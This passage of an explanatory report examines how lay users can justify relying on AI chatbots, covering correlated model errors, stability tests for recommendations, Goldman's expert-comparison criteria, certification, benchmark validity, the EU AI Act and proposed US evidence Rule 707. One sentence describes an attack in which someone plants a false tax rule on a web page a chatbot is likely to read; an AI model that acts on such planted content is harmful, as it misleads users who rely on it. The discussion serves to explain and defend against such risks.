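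If two models each have an error rate of 10 per cent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured this correlation for 15 open models judging false claims. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it for 15 models that were current in June, on a difficult exam and a mixture of easier tests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another.

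| Source of the correlation | Correlation | First system's errors that the second repeats | Accuracy when two 90% systems agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.25 | 33% | 96.2% |
| Chen, difficult exam | 0.38 | 44% | 95.0% |
| Kohli | 0.39 | 45% | 94.9% |
| Chen, easier tests | 0.46 | 52% | 94.3% |
| The invented example | 0.56 | 60% | 93.5% |

The last two columns are only a rough guide, because many of the models in these studies were wrong more than 10 per cent of the time and none of the tests was about tax. But they suggest that 60 per cent is somewhat pessimistic and independence is far too optimistic. A second system would raise the lay user's 90 per cent to about 95, which is right on the threshold for the laptop claim.

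Adding more systems helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli estimates that a panel of *k* models is worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes, where *φ* is the average correlation. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of those people disagreed, so a few of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

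A legal test with a clearer standard had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. A user who knows which system is best at the subject can therefore get less accurate answers by following a majority vote.

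Choosing a second system from a different company offers only limited protection. On the easier tests, Chen found a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different ones. Gorbett and colleagues, who for this question read the models' judgements from their internal states, also found a lower correlation when they mixed families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method and rising from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. The second system's accuracy mattered at least as much as which company made it. Models from different companies can also be more alike than outsiders know. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking a model from Google with one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that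 both got wrong.

People's errors seem to overlap less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures concern the size of errors in predictions, so they are not in the table, but they are a reason to get a second opinion from a bookkeeper or an official page, when one is available, rather than from another chatbot. Magnus reached the same conclusion by reasoning alone, arguing that someone who asks several chatbots is in little better position than someone who asks one. The measurements suggest that this is slightly too harsh when two good systems agree, but about right for the fifth or sixth system.

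### When a recommendation stays the same

Often there is no official page that settles the matter, for example when someone asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for a student. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose that how far a person may rely on such advice depends on how well it survives changes to the question. Their procedure has four levels:

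1. Ask the identical question another ten times.
2. Ask it in other words, for instance by swapping the two options or asking which is worse.
3. Ask about narrower cases, such as engineering students.
4. Ask about broader or neighbouring cases, such as school pupils.

Advice that changes at either of the first two levels has no warrant, here meaning the support behind a recommendation. Advice that first changes at the third level has conditional warrant, and the user has to find out which narrower case applies to them. If it changes only at the fourth, it has basic warrant, and the user should not apply it to other situations. If it never changes, it has strong warrant.

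Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 choices between two options. GPT-5.6 Sol's advice failed one of the first two levels on 25 of the choices, and advice from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did so on 81. The procedure found problems that were not apparent from the models' stated confidence. For example, two models stated 100 per cent confidence when asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but changed their answers when the question was repeated or reworded.

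As evidence that the levels are meaningful, Vardi and Sedoc compared them with the opinions of 63 people. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another more on the choices where the model's advice had stronger warrant (correlations between 0.37 and 0.59). But agreement among people doesn't establish truth either. For example, people split almost evenly on the factual question of whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, while two Claude models gave advice on it that passed every test.

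A second comparison comes closer to testing whether the advice is correct. It used 30 further questions for which experts had already identified the better option. Whenever a model's advice passed the first two levels, it matched the experts' choice. This is encouraging, but models probably tend to get such questions right anyway, since experts have a settled view on them.

The procedure draws on an idea from philosophy. Sosa and Timothy Williamson hold that knowledge requires a "safe" belief, one that could not easily have been false. A stable recommendation could not easily have been *different*, but it may still be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might give the same advice whatever the circumstances, so its advice would always receive strong warrant. GPT-4.1's consistent errors on the science problems show that this can happen, at least at the first level. Instability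 is good evidence that something is wrong with the answer or the question, but stability is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

The third level may be the most useful to lay users because it can reveal facts they did not know to mention. They can ask the system to suggest variations on their situation, then enter each one in a fresh chat. The answer may change if, for example, the purchase predates the business or the price is above some limit, and they would then know what to look up. This method will not reveal exceptions that the system has no information about.

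The lay user can also check whether the system keeps giving the same answer when that answer is wrong. Robert Nozick, another philosopher whom Vardi and Sedoc draw on, asked whether a person would stop believing something if it were false. To apply this test, the user could find a published example in which the tax authority requires the cost to be spread over several years, and ask the system about a laptop bought in those circumstances. If it still answers that the whole business share is deductible this year, its consistent answer about the designer's laptop was no evidence that the answer was correct.

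## Relying on other people's tests and certificates

A lay user can run a few such checks, but companies, researchers and public bodies can run thousands. The user might therefore cite their work and say, "I used it because people who understand tax tested it and found it accurate." People justify relying on medicines and lifts in much the same way. But the user then has to explain why those testers deserve trust.

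### When experts disagree

That is hardest to say when experts contradict one another. Goldman called this the novice/two-expert problem. Two apparent experts give a novice incompatible answers, and the novice has no opinions about the subject, or none they trust enough to choose between the answers. Unlike another expert, the novice can't check each answer against their own knowledge of the subject. A default right to believe what people say doesn't help, because the novice can't believe both answers.

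Goldman thought the philosopher John Hardwig was too gloomy in describing a lay person's trust in experts as blind. Goldman granted that novices usually lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but they may have other reasons for thinking that one expert has a better case than the other. A juror who did not see a crime is in a similar position. She can't check the witnesses' accounts against her own memory, but she can learn whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

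Lay users meet the same problem when two chatbots give them conflicting advice, such as whether to deduct the cost of a laptop this year or spread it over several years. The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls this the "subject/2-AI" problem. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* adopts his term and recommends reasoning about such cases as if the systems were human witnesses, without assuming that they have minds. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use, and each has a counterpart for AI.

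| Kind of evidence | For a human expert | What a user of an AI system can find today |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How well the expert answers a rival's objections | The system's reply to another system's answer |
| Agreement | How many other experts take the same side | Answers from other systems, and reviewers who recommend the product |
| Appraisal by "meta-experts" | Degrees, licences, ratings by peers | Exam scores, leaderboards, tests by outside organisations |
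| Interests and biases | Who pays the expert | Who ran and paid for the tests |
| Track record | Past predictions and repairs | Published error rates and incident reports, and the user's own checks |

According to Goldman, novices can compare two experts without following their arguments. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, a novice can notice this and infer that the first probably knows more. A quick, smooth reply may also be a sign of expertise, though a weak one, since practised debaters reply that way too. This sign doesn't help users compare chatbots, because every chatbot replies at once, in fluent prose, and almost always has a rebuttal. Showing two chatbots each other's answers is still worth a minute, since one may mention an exception that the user can look up.

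For agreement, Goldman used probability theory to work out when a second opinion adds anything. Call the claim *H*, the first expert *X* and the second *Y*. Learning that *Y* agrees should raise the novice's confidence only if

P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

A guru's devoted follower believes whatever the guru believes, so both probabilities are 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence, however accurate the guru is. Agreement from someone who follows the guru 80 per cent of the time also adds none if they follow equally often when the guru is right and when the guru is wrong. The two AI systems in the earlier example, each 90 per cent accurate, pass the test because the second agrees with the first 96 per cent of the time when the first is right but 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong.

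Human reviewers can recommend an AI product without checking the company's claims about it. If ten websites recommend a chatbot for tax because they all copied the accuracy figure in the company's announcement, they would have recommended it even if the figure were wrong, so their recommendations are no better evidence than the announcement alone.

Goldman treats a licence as a special case of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. An accountancy exam covers a small part of what an accountant needs to know, but it works because people who pass have usually studied the rest and will often realise when a case is unusual. An AI system can pass the same exam without that wider knowledge or the ability to recognise unusual cases, so its pass is weaker evidence of competence. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the models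 had high exam scores, but the people using them got poor results.

Information about a tester's interests is often the easiest kind for a novice to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove distortion, because the companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, but readers should still expect a company's study to reach a favourable conclusion. The same caution applies to an AI developer's tests of its own product, which are more credible when they report a weakness than when they report a strength.

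Goldman worried more about a bias that a whole field shares, since asking another expert in the field will not reveal it. For example, researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. If the people who test AI systems do this, a lay user is unlikely to notice.

An expert's track record is often hard to find. Goldman notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness's past. He suggests that people can use the few experts whose records have been checked to decide whether to trust others. Anyone those experts trained probably has similar skills, and those experts can also vouch for experts they did not train. Users make a similar inference when they trust a new model because its predecessor did well, but they have less justification because nobody has tested the new model on their kind of question before letting it answer.

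### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use Goldman's five criteria and that the criteria often work. But he denies that they can give novices what Goldman wanted, which was grounds for trust that distinguish those who trust well from those who trust badly. He argues that in a persistent dispute, novices lack the expertise needed to apply any of the five properly.

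A well-prepared industry spokesman can out-argue a genuine expert who is a poor debater. Agreement among experts counts only if they are independent enough, but scientists rightly rely on one another all the time, and only an insider can tell when they do so too much. Anyone who appeals to meta-experts must decide which meta-experts to trust. Each side can accuse the other of having money or prestige at stake. Even a visible success may prove less than it seems. If a car brakes well after a mechanic has replaced the pads, the mechanic is evidently good at replacing pads, but the old ones may have been fine. Similarly, if a tax authority's website accepts a form that a chatbot helped to complete, that shows the form had no missing fields, but it is little evidence that the user was entitled to the deduction.

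Levy compares novices who try to settle such matters to "epistemic trespassers", experts who judge questions outside their own field. A specialist in how viruses evolve is usually a poor judge of whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Someone with no expertise in either subject is unlikely to do better.

In his view, the criteria extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its degrees, and therefore the people who hold them. The average viewer of Fox News and the average reader of the *New York Times* both respond sensibly to signs of expertise, such as a caption giving a speaker's job and institution. They reach different conclusions about the climate because they started by trusting different sources, and checking credentials more carefully would not make them agree.

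Levy allows that some successes are plain to everyone, and his example is ChatGPT. He has little hope of understanding how it works, but he can easily tell when it breaks down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. He is right about breakdowns, but a wrong answer about the laptop normally looks just like a right one, so chatbots support his objection better than his example suggests. A lay user who finds two conflicting reports on a chatbot's accuracy would need expertise in testing, and some in tax, to judge whether the questions were representative, whether the marking was sound and whether the model had seen the answers in training.

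### What shared trust can do

Thomas Grundmann's chapter *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, which predates Levy's paper, suggests a possible reply to it. Grundmann is nearly as doubtful as Levy about most of the criteria. He gives almost no weight to skill in debate, and he thinks track records help lay people only in subjects where they can see whether predictions come true. But he believes two steps are enough. Lay people can treat members of the scientific community as at least minimally competent, because science selects people by training, open competition and criticism, and then follow the view that most of those members share. They should stop if they learn that a field excludes dissenters or tolerates fraud, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko.

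His example is a German television debate in January 2019 about whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars are harmful at levels near the legal limit. A chest physician argued, wittily, that if they were, smokers would be dead within months. An epidemiologist answered awkwardly, with numbers and references to many studies. Both were professors, and the audience could not tell whom to believe. Viewers could have learned from a few minutes on Wikipedia that only the epidemiologist had done research on the subject. The overwhelming majority of specialists also agreed with the epidemiologist.

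This answer concedes a good deal to Levy. A viewer who thinks the whole field is corrupt will not be moved by its consensus, and Grundmann's first step is itself a decision to trust an institution. But the lay user only has to defend their reliance on the chatbot to a tax inspector, not to somebody who distrusts every public body. If the user tested the chatbot on the tax authority's own worked examples, they extended their trust in the authority to the chatbot, and the inspector can hardly object to their trusting the authority. Levy himself says that extending trust in this way adds some value and that trust in testimony is not groundless. He rejects the idea that the criteria could settle a dispute between people who share no trusted source.

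So the reply succeeds when the user and the person asking trust some of the same institutions, and one of those institutions has assessed this system in this context of use. For AI, the second condition is harder to meet, because scientists may take years to reach a consensus, while a company can replace a model within months. The lay user may trust accountants about tax and computer scientists about language models, and still find nobody who has tested this version on tax questions about equipment used partly for work.

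Levy ends by calling for new institutions too. When people began trading with strangers, trade associations, stock exchanges and food laws partly replaced personal reputation as a basis for trust. He wants similar institutions to make signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability more closely, but admits that whoever runs them will be tempted to abuse their power.

### Four sources of evidence about a computation

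Goldman's five criteria concern people. Durán and Formanek drew up a separate list for computer simulations, and Schmidt and Blatt adopt it as a list of the general sources to consult about any belief that rests on a computer's results:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program performs the intended calculation, and validation compares the results with the world.
2. Robustness analysis, which examines whether a result survives changes in the assumptions or the inputs.
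3. The history of earlier implementations, unsuccessful ones included.
4. Expert knowledge, which people acquire largely by belonging to a group of experts.

The list suits opaque systems because most of this evidence is available without following the computation step by step. It fits chatbots less well than simulations. An engineer who simulates a bridge has equations that the program must solve, so verification can check the program against them. "Answer tax questions correctly" is too vague to check code against, so testers must rely mostly on validation, which here means marking answers. To test robustness, they can reword a question or change details that should not matter. Schmidt and Blatt note that such testing may have to continue because of the threat of deliberate attacks. For instance, someone might put a false tax rule on a web page that the chatbot is likely to read. The history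 of implementations is useful only if it includes the failures, which companies have less reason to publish and users may never notice.

The bookkeeper could gather some evidence of all four kinds. The lay user mostly has to read what others have gathered, and must still decide which experts to believe. Schmidt and Blatt think the original list neglects this problem because it treats expertise as something individuals have. They propose relying on certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognised standards while communities of experts monitor those institutions. They add that trust in a certifier is reasonable mainly in liberal democracies, where free speech lets people expose misconduct.

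### What a certifier has to see and test

A certifier can do little with access only to a chat window. Schmidt and Blatt say that developers must hand over a "construction model" of the system, which lists the main parts and how they work together, the crucial design choices, the problems the developers foresee in particular uses, and what they have done about them. This model shows the certifier where errors are likely to come from, though it falls far short of explaining every output. For a tax chatbot, it would state where the system finds the current year's rules and whether a separate program does the arithmetic. A certifier who learned that the system reads only the beginning of long web pages could write test questions that depend on exceptions near the end of such pages.

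The certifier must also test the people who will use the system, since their beliefs are the ones that matter. Schmidt and Blatt's example is again the rescue robot, which a research project called KIARA is developing for hazards such as dirty bombs. A police officer steers the robot through a suspected bomb laboratory from a safe distance. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to its AI components, and nobody has a full view of how well they worked or what they tested. The robot's radiation map misses sources that are not solid, as well as alpha and beta rays that gamma rays mask. An officer who doesn't know this could send a colleague into danger even if every mark on the map is correct.

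Schmidt and Blatt therefore want certification to cover the officers' training, including whether they know when to distrust the map. This would give the head of operations and the public, who may never have seen the robot, grounds for accepting an officer's judgement. It would also give grounds to the officer, who typically cannot examine the technology either. Only someone in close contact with both the developers and the users could responsibly do without a certifier.

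A police force can choose and train the people who operate its robot, but a chatbot company has millions of users it has never met, so a certifier would have to test a sample of people like those who will rely on the certificate. It might recruit 200 self-employed people with no accounting training, give each a folder of receipts containing one mixed-use purchase, let them use the chatbot however they liked, and check the figure they would enter on a tax return. Suppose the system gets 95 per cent of these cases right when it receives all the facts, but the participants using it get 80 per cent right. The lay user needs the second figure, which has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The bookkeeper would need a separate test with bookkeepers.

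How much a certificate proves depends on how many unreliable systems the certifier lets through. Suppose 100 chatbots apply and 60 are reliable enough. A strict certifier passes 54 of the reliable ones and 4 of the other 40, so 93 per cent of the systems it certifies are reliable. A lenient one passes the same 54 and 20 of the unreliable ones, so the share falls to 73 per cent, though the certificates could look identical. If companies choose and pay their own certifiers, they have a reason to prefer the lenient one, and the drug studies suggest this worry is realistic. Schmidt and Blatt rely on public scrutiny to prevent lenient certification and offer no data on how well existing certifiers perform. A lay user can at least ask whether the certifier has ever refused anyone, because a certificate that every applicant receives doesn't help to distinguish reliable systems from unreliable ones.

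### Reading a published score

For most everyday uses of a chatbot, the nearest thing to a certificate is a benchmark, a standard set of questions on which researchers score different models. Benchmarks improve on a friend's recommendation because most are public, so others can repeat the test, and their scoring follows fixed rules. But it can be unclear what a score measures. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were abilities, so that a model that scores well on a set of mathematics problems "has" mathematical reasoning.

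Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and warned that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. It offers benchmark designers a checklist of good practice, but a lay user has to work from the finished score.

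Suppose a company announces that its chatbot answered 92 per cent of 500 accountancy exam questions correctly. A lay user would first want to know who ran the test and what other tests they ran. If a system's true accuracy is 90 per cent, its best score on ten equally hard exams of this length would be about 92 per cent by luck alone. The company could run all ten and publish only the best score without saying anything false. An outside tester who announced the choice of exam in advance would remove this problem.

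The score also describes a particular version and its settings, such as reasoning effort, which made a large difference in the tests by Kelly and colleagues. A company may report results at the highest setting and give free users a lower one, or test with web search on when the user has it off. If the announcement does not name the version and settings, the user cannot tell whether the score describes the product they are using.

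The exam questions may also differ from the user's own. Exam questions usually state every relevant fact and leave out most of the irrelevant ones, because the examiner knows which facts matter. A lay user doesn't, and may never mention that they bought the laptop before the business opened. Exams may also contain a different share of unusual cases. A user can correct for that only if the company publishes separate scores for routine and unusual questions and the user can tell which kind theirs is.

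Most benchmarks have no users in them at all. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that even putting people into the test may not be enough. Researchers often count reliance as appropriate when users accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But a user may accept a right answer after weighing the evidence, or because the design of the page encouraged them to agree, and the count is the same. Karnatak and colleagues want a system to give users adequate grounds for relying on the particular answer in front of them, and set three conditions beyond accuracy:

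- The system makes its limits clear in a way that users can act on, and keeps doing so when they push back. "Check whether you bought it before you started trading" would qualify, and a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not.
- Users can inspect the evidence for each claim, see why the system chose it, and challenge the result.
- The system treats users and the people its answers affect as credible sources of knowledge, including about their own experience.

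The framework states a principle but gives no way to score systems. It seems too strict as a condition on all reliance. A person may rely on a thermometer without an explanation of its readings, provided that someone has measured how accurate it is when people like them use it. Similarly, a lay user with a good accuracy figure for lay users' questions about mixed-use purchases could defend relying on an answer that came without reasons. When the user has only an average over many kinds of question, the first two conditions matter much more, because they help the user find out whether this question is a difficult one.

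Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, want trust in AI agents to rest on properties that others can verify, including demonstrated competence and openness to being proved wrong. Developers already publish reports, often called system cards, with many of their new models. For a lay user, the most valuable part is probably any list of tasks the model still fails at, since the company had little to gain by including it.

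### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this evidence, mainly for "high-risk" systems such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. As adopted in 2024, the Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the business or public body that uses it.

Under Article 13, providers must give deployers instructions that state what the system is for, how accurate it is and by what measure, and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. Under Article 14, they must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.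 Together these duties come fairly close to what Schmidt and Blatt ask for, which is a description of the system's weaknesses and users who understand them.

Deployers will have to wait for most of it. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026.

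The amendment also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must still promote such knowledge, but the law firm Abreu Advogados explains that they no longer have to ensure any specific level of it. An accountancy firm could presumably comply by running a course without checking whether the staff who took it can spot a wrong answer. Knowledge about AI only weakly predicted good self-assessment in the study by Fernandes and colleagues, so a test of error detection would be more useful to the firm's clients than proof of attendance.

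The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to show that the system meets the requirements before it reaches the market. For most of the uses in Annex III, however, the 2024 text lets providers do this assessment themselves, without an outside certifier. A general chatbot that answers a designer's question about a laptop is not on the high-risk list, so neither the lay user nor the bookkeeper has a right to the instructions. Makers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, which Schmidt and Blatt see as a legal counterpart to the construction model. This documentation goes to regulators and to companies that build products on these models, but ordinary users do not normally see it.

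### Machine-generated evidence in American courts

A court may also have to decide whether someone can rely on a machine's output, and American judges have long experience with the human version of the question. From 1923 to 1993, as Goldman recounts, the governing test for scientific testimony was whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of several considerations, along with others such as peer review. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party who calls an expert to show that, more likely than not:

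- the expert's knowledge will help the court;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert has applied them reliably to the case at hand.

A party could avoid these requirements by submitting a machine's output without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707, which a committee of the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would require courts to apply the same four requirements before admitting machine output that would count as expert evidence if it came from a witness. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

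The chatbot's answer about the deduction would not fall under the rule, because judges decide questions of law themselves. But suppose the designer is in federal court over how much they used the laptop for work. They offer an AI system's analysis of the laptop's activity log, which concludes that half the use was for work. Under Rule 707, the designer would have to show that the log was complete enough, that the system reliably sorts work from private use, and that it did so with this log. The government would not have to prove the system unreliable. To meet the third requirement, the designer would need evidence about the context of use, and a high score on a general benchmark would not be enough.

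Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on rules for AI. The obstacles include the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making compared with the technology, and disagreement over how to define AI. The burden is a serious objection. A designer with a few hundred dollars at stake could not afford to commission tests of a commercial system, so a strict rule might reserve machine evidence for parties who can pay for experts. But without the requirement, opponents would have to find faults in a system whose workings they may have no right to see.

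Without the new rule, the designer would still have to authenticate the analysis under Rule 901, for example with evidence that the system produces accurate results. That standard is lower, since the evidence only has to be strong enough that a reasonable jury could accept it. But the designer would still need to show that whatever accuracy figure the software company publishes applies to the log of one particular laptop.
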